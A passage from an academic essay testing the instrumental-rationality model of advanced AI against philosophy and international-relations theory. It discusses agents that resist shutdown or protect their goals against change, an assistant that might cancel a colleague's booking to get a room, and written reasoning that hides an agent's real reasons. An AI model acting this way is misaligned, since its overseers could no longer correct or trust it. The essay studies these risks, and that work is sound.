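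Thorstad objects that the method makes agents worse at their work. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short trajectory or two in a long one. A neutral agent chooses each half the time and collects 1.5 coins on average, while an agent that always chooses the long one collects two. The neutral agent still has a perfect usefulness score, because it collects everything available at whichever length it chooses. If the long trajectory offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would average 50.5 and its score would still be perfect. Thorstad compares this to reasoning that you will be better off not having paid your taxes whether or not you go to jail for evasion, which ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. He notes that Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure departs from the ordinary meaning of usefulness.

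The loss is partly deliberate, since an agent that always ran for longer when doing so improved its results would be the kind that resists shutdown. But developers want agents that finish long tasks, and many harmless ways of finishing a task involve running for longer. They would have reason to train the gap away wherever it reduces performance, even if no trader ever tried to exploit it.

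## Philosophical accounts of reasoning about ends and means

Decision theory takes an agent's preferences as given and works out what is consistent with them. Philosophers of practical reason ask what it is to have an end, what having one commits an agent to, and whether an agent can reason from one end to another. Their answers bear mainly on two of the model's claims, that ends stay fixed and that agents judge means only by how well they serve those ends.

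### Take the means or give up the end

Most of these discussions start from the instrumental principle. If an agent intends an end and believes that some action is a necessary means to it, the agent must either intend that action or give up the end. A traveller violates this principle if she intends to catch the morning train and believes that she must leave home by eight to catch it, but does not intend to leave by then. She can resolve the conflict by deciding to leave by eight or by deciding not to take the train. She could also stop believing that she must leave by eight, but only if she has evidence that she can leave later.

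Philosophers distinguish two ways to read the requirement:

- Narrow scope: if you intend E and believe that M is necessary for E, then rationality requires you to intend M.
- Wide scope: rationality requires that, if you intend E and believe that M is necessary for E, you intend M.

On the narrow reading, anyone who intends to poison a rival is rationally required to intend to get poison. On the wide reading, the requirement applies to the combination of attitudes, so the poisoner can also satisfy it by dropping the plan. Many philosophers prefer the wide reading for this reason. But it leaves open whether to intend the means or give up the end, so it doesn't by itself require anyone to keep an end. It also applies only to the attitudes an agent has at one time. Some philosophers defend further requirements that hold across time, but these can be very weak. John Broome, for example, accepts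 little more than that it is irrational to lose an intention by forgetting it, which leaves people free to change their minds on purpose.

The instrumental principle barely constrains the choice in the meeting-room case. Cancelling the colleague's booking isn't a necessary means as long as asking her might work, so an assistant that intends to get the room satisfies the principle whether it asks or cancels. If she refuses and there is no other way to get the room, cancelling becomes necessary. The principle then allows the assistant either to cancel or to give up on the room and tell the user that it couldn't get it. The idea that it must pick the more effective of two possible means comes from the claim that agents maximise, which is much stronger than the instrumental principle.

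Philosophers also disagree about why violating the principle is a fault. John Brunero argues that this is because at least one of the agent's attitudes must fail at its own aim. If the traveller leaves after eight, either she misses the train and her intention fails, or she catches it and her belief was false. Lee, in *Brunero's Non-Normative Disjunctivism and Means-Ends Reasoning*, objects that people can justly criticise her as irrational, and that she can't answer them by saying she has no reason to be coherent. Brunero's explanation is easier to apply to machines, because a system can malfunction in this way whether or not it is open to criticism.

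### Commitments, plans, reasons and vague ends

Fehige's *Instrumentalism* discusses the doctrine, often attributed to Hume, that reason governs only the choice of means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this doctrine seems to threaten morality's rational authority. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), Christine Korsgaard argued that it also undermines itself. A principle can guide people only if they are able to violate it. But suppose a person's end is whatever she wants most, and her actions reveal what she wants most. If she says she wants to get fit but stays on the sofa, then her end was rest, and she hasn't failed to take the means to it. To make room for error, we have to distinguish the ends a person has set herself from the desires that happen to move her. Korsgaard thought that setting oneself an end means committing to it as something there is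 reason to pursue, so instrumental reason can't be the only kind of practical reason.

The first half of this argument raises the same problem as the as-if reading, which can't count any behaviour as a mistake. The second half is easier to resist. A smoker may believe that she has no good reason to smoke, intend to have a cigarette anyway, and then fail to bring a lighter. She seems to have made a mistake about means even though she doesn't endorse the end. A follower of Hume can also allow for mistakes without appealing to reasons for ends, by treating a desire as a lasting disposition that a tired or distracted person sometimes fails to act on.

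On Korsgaard's account, the user's instruction doesn't automatically give the assistant an end. If the assistant adopts the end because it sees people's meetings as worth arranging, it has the same reason to care about the colleague's meeting. If it just feeds the instruction into a search for the best action, it isn't reasoning instrumentally in her sense, though it may still cancel the booking.

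Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) focuses on the limits on people's time and attention. People can't weigh all their options at every moment, so they make partial plans and fill in the details later. Someone who has decided to fly to Boston on Tuesday starts to think about which flight to take, and stops considering invitations to lunch at home that day. The plan gives her problems to solve and rules out some options before she compares the rest. She also tends not to reconsider it unless something important changes. The usual objection is that this can't explain why she should stick to the plan when she can see that dropping it would be better. Bratman appeals to the benefits of a general habit of not reconsidering, but a habit can be worth having even if some of the actions it produces are mistakes.

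An assistant that plans in this way might have a policy of leaving other people's bookings alone, and so never compare cancelling a booking with asking the colleague. It might also wait for the colleague's answer without recalculating every minute. But it could equally have a policy of cancelling whenever the user is in a hurry, because Bratman's account describes how plans work and places few limits on what they contain.

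On reasons-responsive views, the agent has to get the reasons right. Joseph Raz, in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, argues that there is no separate requirement to take the means to one's ends. A good reason to pursue an end also gives reason to do things that help achieve it, but merely adopting an end doesn't create a reason to pursue it. So the colleague's booking counts against cancelling whether or not anyone gave the assistant a goal that covers it, and a medical emergency in the corridor might outweigh it. Raz's view has difficulty with a poisoner who forgets the poison. She had no good reason to bring it, yet she has failed as a planner. Raz can say that her capacity to reason is malfunctioning, but then this capacity is much of what an AI forecaster means by instrumental rationality, and it has little to do with good reasons.

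Other philosophers, including David Wiggins and Henry Richardson, think that much deliberation consists of working out what a vague end amounts to. A person who wants a good holiday usually considers options such as the mountains and the coast, and in doing so decides what a good holiday would be for her this year. She doesn't start with a precise measure of holidays and search for the highest score. Similarly, the assistant may first need to work out what "secure a meeting room" means here. If the user just needs to talk to four people that afternoon, a video call might do, and the assistant wouldn't need to disturb the colleague.

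An agent could abuse the freedom to specify its own ends. A student who wants to avoid the work of learning French might "specify" that goal as being able to order a coffee. Richardson answers that a good specification has to fit the agent's other commitments, such as the student's plan to study in Lyon. This requirement gives some guidance to an agent with many ends, but none to an agent with only one.

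In *Rational Powers in Action III*, Sergio Tenenbaum considers vague ends that take a long time to achieve. He calls baking a cake a "gappy" action because the baker also does things in the meantime that aren't means to the cake. Writing a book is gappier still. A writer could take every afternoon off and never write the book, even though none of her choices dooms it. In Tenenbaum's view, she can be irrational over the whole period without being irrational at any moment in it. In *The extended theory of instrumental rationality and means-ends coherence*, Brunero argues that Tenenbaum's theory is too narrow because it applies only to ends that an agent is already acting on, while someone can be irrational about an intention before she begins to carry it out.

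### Is it irrational to abandon a goal?

The instrumental principle lets an agent give up its end, so it doesn't support Omohundro and Bostrom's prediction that agents will protect their goals. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) gives the usual argument for the prediction, which is that an agent is more likely to achieve a goal if it keeps it. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that rationality still doesn't require an agent to keep its goals.

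They distinguish means-rationality, which is their name for instrumental rationality, from ends-rationality, which is choosing ends on the basis of reasons. Defenders of instrumental convergence can rely only on means-rationality, since they want their thesis to hold for agents with almost any goal. An ends-rational agent might find reasons to drop its goal. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

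1. Means-rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to the goals it has.
2. While the agent still has a goal, it can't yet have failed to achieve that goal because of abandoning it.
3. Once it has abandoned the goal, it no longer has to take the means to it.
4. So there is no time at which abandoning the goal violates means-rationality.

In one example, Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she decides to abandon this goal. On Tuesday a friend offers her cake and she declines. She didn't turn down any cake on Monday, and by Tuesday eating it was no longer her goal.

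One objection, which Southan and colleagues call the delay objection, is that Ronya still has the goal on Monday when she decides to drop it, and can foresee what will happen on Tuesday. They accept that it is normally irrational for an agent to ensure that it will later lack the means to its goal. But they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself, because the agent will never fail at a goal it still has.

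In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, Southan agreed that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and is therefore usually rational. He denied only that abandoning the goal is irrational, and he didn't predict that AI systems would abandon their goals. The argument also doesn't apply to systems that can't change their goals, or to agents with another reason to keep them, such as a person whose wellbeing depends on having consistent values.

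One critic in the discussion replied with a case about Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. She doesn't press it. The critic argued that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and pressing it is a necessary means. On this view, means-irrationality is the failure to take the means, so it doesn't matter that she will have stopped caring about the wall by the time it is left unpainted.

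The critic is right about Marian, but Ronya's case is different. For the rest of the first day, Marian intends to paint the wall, believes that she must press the button to do so, and doesn't intend to press it, a combination that the instrumental principle rules out. Ronya gives up her goal at the moment she decides not to keep it, so she may never have the forbidden combination of attitudes. Tenenbaum would deny that this settles the matter for agents in general, since he thinks that people can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. But the writer in his example still intends to write the book throughout, while Ronya no longer has her goal. If means-rationality requires only the instrumental principle, Southan and colleagues seem to be right about her.

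A maximiser does more than satisfy that principle, though. It treats the decision to keep or drop a goal as a choice like any other, and gives each option a score. Another critic on the forum compared two ways in which it might do this. Let V*ₜ* be the agent's utility function at time *t*, let V₀ be the one it has when it makes the decision, and let *sₜ* be the state of the world at time *t*:

Current goal: E[Σ V₀(*sₜ*)]

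Changing goal: E[Σ V*ₜ*(*sₜ*)]

Suppose a machine that makes ten paperclips a day will run for ten days, and after the first day it can change its goal and make cakes instead. If it scores the future by its current goal, keeping the goal is worth 100 and changing it is worth 10, so it keeps the goal. If it scores each day by the goal it will have on that day, the cakes count too, and it has a reason to adopt whatever goal is easiest to satisfy. The critic found the second kind of agent very strange. Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter had earlier studied both kinds of agent formally in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, and concluded that an agent resists changes to its goal if it uses its current goal to evaluate the future.

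Southan suggested a third possibility, in which an agent evaluates the future by its current goal but ignores any failures after it drops that goal. Ronya would then expect no failures whether she keeps her goal or abandons it, so she has no reason to prefer either. But this works only because her goal is to avoid turning down cake, and she can't fail at that goal once she no longer has it. The paperclip machine's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Even if it counts only the paperclips it makes while it has that goal, keeping the goal gives it 100 and changing it gives it 10.

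The timing problem is therefore a good objection to the claim that every rational agent must protect its goals, but a much weaker one to the prediction that a maximiser will. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a reply to the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig, limits that prediction to an agent that is purely fixated on maximising its utility function and intelligent enough to foresee that an action would alter that function. Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, finds some bias toward keeping desires even when an agent's desires are random.

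The critic who compared the two formulas thought there were also more specific reasons to expect AI systems to protect their goals. Humans tend to protect what they value, current AI systems seem to do so to some extent, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that don't. Southan found this plausible but pointed out that the argument is about the systems people are likely to build, whereas Omohundro and Bostrom wanted a conclusion that would hold even for a superintelligence unlike anything we know.

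### Could a superintelligence see that its goal is foolish?

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon challenged the assumption that a superintelligence would lack ends-rationality. Häggström (2021) explains their argument and replies to it in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. Müller and Cannon reconstruct the case for existential risk from AI as having two premises, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think "intelligence" changes its meaning between the two. The first premise is about general intelligence, which covers every kind of thinking humans can do, and the second is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goals one has. They argue that a system with superhuman general intelligence would also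 be superhuman at reasoning about ethics, and should therefore notice that killing everyone for the sake of its goal would be wrong.

Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligence whose goal is to win at the board game Go. People who worry about AI readily suppose that it will realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, but not that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. Müller and Cannon see no good reason to treat these cases differently. They say a defender of the argument would have to claim one of four things: that the system can't reflect on its goals, that it can but wouldn't, that it would reflect but never revise them, or that it would revise them but not act on the new ones.

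Häggström rejects the first because a superintelligence can by definition think about anything humans can. He rejects the last because, in AI, a system's goal just is whatever it acts to achieve. He thinks a superintelligence would sometimes reflect on its final goals, though he isn't sure how often. But he thinks it would rarely revise them, for the reason Omohundro and Bostrom gave: a paperclip maximiser would judge any rival goal by the number of paperclips it led to.

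Like Bostrom, Häggström allows for exceptions. Suppose a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser and threatens to destroy it, along with every paperclip it can find, unless the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser obeys, its captor will create and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximiser should change its goal, because that leads to more paperclips.

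Häggström distinguishes being able to consider a thought from being able to conclude that it is true. For example, greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. He applies this to the thought that keeping a promise is better when everything else is equal. If "better" means "leads to more victories at Go", the thought is false, and a superintelligent Go player would know that. If "better" means something else, such as "follows the Ten Commandments", the system could discover that keeping promises is better without being motivated by that fact.

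This is a strong reply if the system has a single, fixed goal, but Häggström partly assumes that it does. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip maximiser couldn't come to see that another goal was worthier and switch to it. Häggström answered that its goal would then never have been to maximise paperclips, but to do so until it found something worthier. On that reasoning, no change of mind could count against the claim that final goals are fixed. He concedes in the paper that his answer is somewhat circular, because it presupposes that such stable final goals are possible.

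Häggström also identifies three conditions that would have to hold for Müller and Cannon to be right. There would have to be objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to discover them, and discovering them would have to make the agent act on them. Philosophers dispute all three. Häggström is sceptical, and points out that even if they all hold, the true morality might not favour human survival.

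Another explanation of how people revise their ends doesn't need any of this. In a forum discussion titled *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, one participant suggested that people who reason about ethics are weighing some of their desires against others. Human desires come from many instincts that don't fit together neatly, so thinking about the same thing in two ways can produce conflicting desires. If this is right, an agent with one precise goal has nothing to weigh it against, and Häggström's prediction holds. An agent with many loosely related goals might change a good deal when it reflects, though not necessarily toward anything humans would call moral.

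Häggström discusses a related suggestion by Stuart Armstrong, who pictured an agent's changing goals as a path through a space of possible goals. If intelligence is compatible with any goal, the path could end almost anywhere. If intelligence leads to moral truth, there is only one end point. There could also be several end points, and an agent's starting goals would determine which one it reached. In that case, developers would not need to get an AI's goals exactly right at first, as long as those goals were close enough to a good end point.

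### Practices and imposed ends

Peli Grietzer goes further than Müller and Cannon, arguing in *After Orthogonality* that rational people don't direct their actions at separate final goals at all. Their actions are rational because they fit practices, such as mathematics or medicine. A practice includes activities, standards for judging them, and the skills and resources that keep it going. A mathematician cares about good mathematics, but she doesn't treat it as a quantity to increase by any available means. If she faked a proof to attract money to her department, she would fail as a mathematician even if the money led to more good mathematics.

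Sylvan develops a similar idea in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, which replaces acting in order to achieve ends with acting for the sake of values that the agent does more than promote. Weber's witness, for example, tells the truth for the sake of honesty and wouldn't tell one lie to prevent two. An office assistant that had learned the practice of sharing an office would ask the colleague, because that is how colleagues arrange these things.

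However, fitting a practice doesn't make an action good, since a gang of skilled burglars has standards and traditions too. People within a practice also pursue definite results. A surgeon wants the patient to survive, and picks the technique most likely to achieve that. Grietzer's idea is more plausible as an account of which means a person will consider than as a replacement for means-ends reasoning. Read this way, it conflicts with the model's claim about means but allows for plenty of planning.

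*An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) defends a view closer to the standard predictions, without assuming that an AI system has ends of its own. Aristotle distinguished natural things, which have their ends within them, from artefacts, whose ends come from outside. An oak grows and reproduces by nature, but wood has no natural tendency to become a bed. Fourie treats AI systems as complicated artefacts. Developers, companies and users impose ends on them through design, training and deployment, and these ends may conflict.

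Fourie then uses Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, which is what must be the case for a given end to come about. If the end is a bed, the structure has to be stable and roughly flat. If developers reward a system for long-term planning and deploy it where resources are scarce, acquiring resources may become necessary in the same sense, even though nobody chose that as a goal. Other behaviour may be accidental. Aristotle's example is a man who goes to market and happens to meet someone who owes him money. Similarly, training data, a user's request and a quirk of the infrastructure might combine to produce behaviour that looks like pursuit of an instrumental goal. Fourie concludes that developers should manage instrumental goals as normal features of such systems, for instance by shortening planning horizons, and shouldn't expect to remove them like bugs.

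The comparison with the bed helps because it doesn't require the system to want anything. But hypothetical necessity covers only what an end requires. The assistant doesn't need to cancel the booking to get the meeting room if asking might still work, and many tasks don't require more resources than the system already has. A system may also fail to do what is necessary for its end, just as a badly made bed may wobble. Fourie can therefore conclude that a system will do what is necessary only if training has made it reliably find and take the necessary means. Instrumental goals may also be easier to remove than he suggests, since his own example of a shorter planning horizon works by making them unnecessary.

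### Descriptions of agents and designs for them

Most of these philosophers were describing rational people, and a capable AI need not resemble such people. Like a competent poisoner, a system could be very good at planning and entirely unmoved by the reasons that matter to Raz. Korsgaard's account describes what a system would need to set its own ends, but a developer could build a system that lacked this and still cancelled bookings very efficiently.

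Bratman's account has had the most influence on how agents are actually designed. From the 1980s, computer scientists built "belief-desire-intention" agents, programs that store their current plans separately from their goals and use those plans to limit what they consider next. In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested such agents in a simulated grid world where targets appeared and disappeared. Bold agents finished each plan before reconsidering, while cautious agents reconsidered after every step. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time deliberating, but cautious agents did better when it changed quickly. So an agent that doesn't constantly look for the best action can outperform one that does, at least when thinking takes time. However, programmers built these commitments into the agents, so the experiment doesn't show whether a system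 would acquire them through training.

To find out which account describes a given system, we need cases where the accounts predict different behaviour. Suppose the office assistant is waiting for the colleague to answer its request to swap when a slightly better option appears. A system that plans as Bratman describes would probably keep waiting, while a maximiser that could recalculate without using extra time or compute would switch. Now suppose the assistant learns that the colleague booked the room to comfort a bereaved employee. If it responds to reasons, it should become more reluctant to cancel, even though nobody told it that such things matter, whereas an assistant with a fixed penalty for overriding colleagues would not. A defender of the model could reply that the penalty should vary with the importance of the colleague's meeting, but that again revises the utility function to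 fit the behaviour.

Grietzer claims that human reasoning fits practices, and he thinks developers should build AI systems that reason in the same way. This makes sense only if capable agents don't have to be maximisers, and human mathematicians and doctors are some evidence that they don't. But humans have limited time and memory, and grow up among people who teach them their practices and correct their mistakes. An AI system with much greater resources, trained mainly to get results, might not develop the same restraint.

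## Accounts of rationality in international relations

Unlike people learning mathematics or medicine, states have nobody above them to correct them. A government that seizes a neighbour's province may suffer for it, but no court or police force can reliably stop it. Scholars of international relations call this absence of a higher authority anarchy, a term that here does not mean general disorder. They have long argued about whether powerful actors in this position choose as instrumental reasoners. If states do, an observer who knows a state's situation can predict much of its behaviour without knowing its leaders' private thoughts. People who forecast the behaviour of advanced AI hope to predict it in a similar way, and they too are studying an actor that others might be unable to restrain.

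### Offensive realism

Realists hold that states compete for power and security because nobody else will protect them. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), the political scientist John Mearsheimer set out a version that he called offensive realism. It makes five assumptions:

- No authority stands above states.
- Great powers have weapons with which they can seriously hurt one another.
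- No state can be certain of another state's intentions.
- Survival is a great power's primary goal. Mearsheimer means that it wants to keep its territory intact and run its own political affairs.
- Great powers are rational. They understand their surroundings and think strategically about how to survive in them.

Mearsheimer derives power-seeking from these assumptions, though none of them gives a state any wish to conquer. Two countries might both be content to live in peace, but each sees that the other has an army and can't rule out that the other will use it, perhaps under some later government. Neither can call on anyone for rescue. Since each puts survival first, each wants to be so strong that the other's intentions don't matter. But whatever makes one country safer in this way makes the other less safe, so the other arms as well.

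Mearsheimer thinks the safest position is hegemony, in which one state dominates all the others. Because oceans put global hegemony out of reach, in his view, great powers try to dominate their own region and prevent anyone else from dominating another. They hold back when they lack the means to expand, but they don't decide that they already have enough power. He still held this view in 2026, writing that "States in anarchy have no choice but to compete", according to India's World's summary of his article, both titled *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*. Like Omohundro and Bostrom, he starts from modest premises about an actor's ends and situation and concludes that the actor will want almost unlimited power.

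In *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism?*, Slenzok (2025) argues that this conclusion follows only if states value survival above any amount of anything else. Mearsheimer ranks survival first because a state has to survive to achieve its other goals. But people need health for almost everything they do, and they still risk it for other things. Money that a state spends on tanks can't pay for schools. Extra security also becomes less valuable as a state gets safer. A small country that depends on its allies would gain a lot from becoming a regional power like Turkey, but Turkey would gain less from dominating its region. This idea is already familiar to realists, since *What Sustains Wars* includes diminishing marginal utility in the kind of rationality that structural realism attributes to states.

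Suppose a great power has a 97% chance of surviving the century, and that dominating its region would raise this to 99% but reduce its prosperity by 3 units. If survival is worth 100 units, the extra two percentage points are worth 2, less than the prosperity lost, so the state shouldn't expand. If survival is worth 200, they are worth 4, so it should. Mearsheimer therefore needs states to value survival highly, rather than absolutely as Slenzok claims. But whether a state should expand then depends on how much it values survival and how much prosperity it would lose, whereas Mearsheimer presents expansion as a general rule. A state that did value survival absolutely would violate the continuity axiom, so it wouldn't be an expected-utility maximiser.

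The example also assumes that trying to dominate a region makes a state safer. Slenzok, following earlier critics, points out that four of the five attempts Mearsheimer describes failed disastrously: those by Napoleonic France, Germany under Wilhelm II, Germany under Hitler, and Japan. Only the United States succeeded, and its neighbours were unusually weak.

Slenzok also asks whose survival is at stake. North Koreans might be better off if South Korea absorbed their state, just as a firm's owners can profit from a merger. Mearsheimer and his co-author Sebastian Rosato reply that firms exist to make money, whereas "political entities exist in order to exist". Slenzok doubts that this describes the interests of the people who run states. Leaders usually outlive the wars they lose. They often face more danger from rivals at home than from foreign armies, and some, such as Alexander Lukashenko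 of Belarus, rely on a foreign power to stay in office. Slenzok concedes that a state whose existence is under threat comes closer to Mearsheimer's description. However, the theory is mainly about great powers, which are among the safest states in the world.

### Why rational states would fight

Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that, because war takes lives and money, both sides would have done better to agree beforehand to whatever settlement ends it. To explain a war between rational states, one therefore has to show what stopped them from reaching such a deal. It isn't enough to say that no authority prevented the war or that one side expected to gain from it.

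Suppose that states A and B dispute a territory worth 1, that A would win a war with probability *p*, and that fighting would cost A *a* and B *b*. Their expected utilities from war are:

EU(A) = *p* − *a*

EU(B) = (1 − *p*) − *b*

Any deal that gives A a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b* is better for both states than war. If A has a 70% chance of winning and war would cost each side 0.1, fighting is worth 0.6 to A and 0.2 to B, so both would prefer any deal that gives A between 0.6 and 0.8 of the territory to fighting. Such deals always exist if war costs something, the states can divide the territory in any proportion, and neither state enjoys taking risks.

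Fearon finds two main reasons why rational states might still miss bargains that both prefer to war. One is that states have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it. Suppose A can't tell whether war would cost B 0.05 or 0.25, and thinks the two equally likely. B can expect 0.25 from fighting if its costs are low, but only 0.05 if they are high. If A demands 0.75, B accepts either way. If A demands 0.95, B accepts if its costs are high and fights if they are low. A can expect 0.60 from war, so the larger demand gives it an expected 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.775. This is more than 0.75, so A makes the larger demand and accepts an even chance of war. B can't prevent this by announcing that it is willing to fight, because it would make the same announcement if it were bluffing.

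The other reason is that states can't always commit to keeping an agreement. Suppose the territory yields 1 a year for two years. A would win a war this year with probability 0.7, but only 0.3 next year, because B is growing stronger. Each side loses 0.1 by fighting, and the winner keeps the territory until the end of the second year. Attacking now is worth 2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3 to A. Next year, A would settle for 0.2 to avoid a war, so B will offer no more than that. Even if B gives up the whole territory this year, A can expect a total of only 1.2, so it attacks. Both would prefer a deal in which A gets everything this year and 0.4 next year. That would give A 1.4 and B 0.6, compared with 1.3 and 0.5 from war now, but nobody can make B keep its promise once it is stronger.

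Fearon also considers disputes over things that can't be divided, such as a throne, as an explanation for war. He finds this explanation less convincing because states can usually offer each other something else in compensation. Powell (2006) later argued that these disputes are really commitment problems as well.

Fearon's states fit the instrumental model very well, but they don't fight whenever their goals conflict. Anyone who forecasts that an agent will fight for its ends therefore has to explain why it couldn't get a better result by bargaining. Fearon doesn't try to explain every war. He says that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would be a more accurate name for the explanations he studies, and he leaves aside leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while their citizens suffer the losses, although he thinks such cases are very important in practice.

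### Selection without rational actors

Kenneth Waltz thought a theory of international politics need not assume that actors are rational. *Theory of International Politics* (1979) compares states to firms in a competitive market. Firms that waste money tend to go bankrupt, and the survivors behave roughly as if they were trying to maximise profit, whether or not their managers know why their methods work. In the same way, states that defend themselves poorly lose out to others, and governments copy whatever seems to succeed. After Prussia defeated Austria and France in the nineteenth century, for example, other countries imitated its general staff and conscription system.

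This gives the as-if reading a mechanism, but Waltz observed that states disappear much less often than firms, so selection has fewer chances to remove the ones that choose badly. Waltz also drew a more moderate conclusion than Mearsheimer from very similar assumptions. He expected other states to unite against any state that became too powerful, which makes seeking hegemony a poor way to stay safe.

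Competition also doesn't necessarily produce actors that are good at surviving. Imagine twenty states of equal size. Ten are cautious, and each of the other ten fights a war that gives it a 20% chance of doubling its territory and an 80% chance of disappearing. On average, two of those ten will win and become the largest states in the system. Someone who studied only the great powers would conclude that states survive by expanding, even though expansion destroyed most of the states that tried it.

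Selection could shape AI agents more strongly than it shapes states, since developers replace models far more often than wars eliminate countries. But developers and customers decide which agents count as successful. Customers might drop an office assistant that cancelled colleagues' bookings, even if it secured more rooms than its competitors.

### Credible theories and open debate

In *How States Think* (2023), Mearsheimer and Rosato reject the idea that rational leaders maximise expected utility. Gluck (2023), in *What Makes a State Rational?*, a review of the book, explains that they think nobody can work out the probabilities of outcomes in international politics. Leaders rely instead on theories, which are simplified accounts of how some part of the world works. A state's decision is rational if it meets two conditions:

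- It rests on a credible theory, which has realistic assumptions, a coherent account of causes and good evidence behind it.
- It comes out of a deliberative process, in which the main policymakers debate freely and one person makes the final choice if they can't agree.

Mearsheimer and Rosato call a state's decision rational if it rests on a credible theory and results from a deliberative process, even if it ends in disaster. The process can fail this test if participants lie, coerce one another or withhold information. Mearsheimer and Rosato reject expected-utility maximisation, but they keep the fixed end from Mearsheimer's earlier theory by saying that a rational state ranks survival above its other goals.

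Insight Turkey's *How States Think*, another review of the book, lists Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 among the decisions that Mearsheimer and Rosato defend. Many scholars have called the attack irrational because it started a war with a country that had several times Japan's industrial capacity. The United States had cut off Japan's oil that summer and wanted Japan to withdraw from China. Japan's leaders debated for months. They feared that their forces would soon run out of fuel, and that giving in would end Japan's position as a great power. A realist can make sense of their choosing a dangerous war over certain decline.

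The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 overthrew Saddam Hussein within weeks, but Mearsheimer and Rosato judge that the decision to invade rested on theories that weren't credible and was made without proper deliberation. Some of the invasion's supporters expected that removing him would quickly produce a stable democracy and encourage democracy elsewhere in the region. When the army's chief of staff told senators that occupying Iraq would take several hundred thousand soldiers, the deputy secretary of defense publicly dismissed the estimate.

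An expected-utility theorist could judge Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor rational or irrational, depending on how much Japan's leaders valued peace. Suppose they gave war a 10% chance of saving the empire, worth 1, and a 90% chance of ruin, worth 0, so that war had an expected utility of 0.1. Attacking was then their best option if they valued peace as a lesser power at 0.05, but not if they valued it at 0.3. An advantage of Mearsheimer and Rosato's test is that historians can apply it by looking at what the leaders believed and how they argued, without inferring their utilities from the attack itself.

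Mearsheimer and Rosato's test of rationality is less useful for forecasting, because they accept several families of theory as credible and these can recommend opposite policies. The families include realism, liberalism, which emphasises the gains from cooperation, and constructivism, which emphasises the role of ideas. Mearsheimer and Rosato say that when President Clinton's advisers disagreed about expanding NATO, both sides had credible theories and debated openly. They conclude that the decision to expand was rational, but by their test a decision not to expand could have been rational too.

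Gluck doubts that Mearsheimer and Rosato's account of individual leaders differs from expected-utility maximisation. A theory about how the world works helps leaders judge which outcomes are likely, and rough judgements are often enough. For example, the United States sensibly puts more effort into preventing terrorist attacks than into preparing for a British landing in Massachusetts. Gluck also finds the case studies too short to show that the debates were as open as their test of rationality requires. On Vietnam, for example, Mearsheimer and Rosato establish that President Johnson met his advisers, but say almost nothing about what they discussed.

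Political psychologists object in their own reply, *How Political Psychologists Think* (2024), that Mearsheimer and Rosato mistake changes to particular assumptions in a model for a rejection of rationality. A psychologist might find, for instance, that leaders care more about losing a province than about gaining one of equal value. This changes how we model their preferences, but it doesn't mean that they choose irrationally. The psychologists also find conceptual problems in defining rationality through credible theories, and argue that the book's conclusions go beyond its evidence. Somebody has to decide which theories are credible, and if scholars do this after they know what a government did, they can make the test fit the case, much as an economist can with a utility function.

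A language-model agent that writes out its reasoning before acting leaves a record similar to the minutes of a cabinet meeting. An observer could use this record to judge whether the agent used sound theories and considered objections. But ministers sometimes record reasons that played no part in their decision, and an agent's written reasoning may also include reasons that did not affect its choice.

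### Doing what one's role requires

The political scientists James March and Johan Olsen made a more basic objection to instrumental accounts in *The Institutional Dynamics of International Political Orders* (1998). They contrasted a logic of expected consequences, in which actors choose by comparing results, with a logic of appropriateness, in which actors ask what someone in their role should do in their situation. Weber's witness reasons in the second way, but so does an official who follows a procedure out of habit, without strong convictions about it.

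A government that discovers a hostile country's ambassador is a spy usually expels him, though it might learn more by imprisoning and questioning him. This can be explained in terms of consequences, as the government fearing for its own ambassadors, or in terms of appropriateness, as civilised governments not imprisoning diplomats. We could tell which explanation is right only from a case in which the government could harm the ambassador and be sure that nobody would find out.

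March and Olsen thought that actors follow both of these logics, and they discussed several ways of combining them. An actor may use whichever logic is clearer in the situation, so a diplomat who can't foresee the consequences follows the rule. Rules may also limit the options before calculation begins, as they do for the rule-following office assistant. Or people may adopt a rule because it benefits them, then keep following it without checking whether it still does.

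Appropriateness can become as empty as expected utility if we identify the role only after seeing the behaviour. If a minister cuts the army's budget, we can say that this is what a finance minister should do, and if the minister protects it, that this is what a patriot should do. To predict the choice, we have to know beforehand which role the minister will adopt and which rules come with it.

Mantilla, in *Conforming instrumentalists*, provides evidence that states mix the two logics. He studied American and British archives to find out why both countries joined the 1949 Geneva Conventions, which protect wounded soldiers, prisoners and civilians in war. Officials calculated their national interests, especially over the provisions that would be hardest to obey, but they referred more often to social considerations. British officials thought that a civilised state should take the lead on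 such a treaty, and Americans worried about what they called the court of public opinion. Mantilla calls this combination conforming instrumentalism. This account leaves some room for an instrumental reading, because a government may want a good reputation for the benefits it brings.

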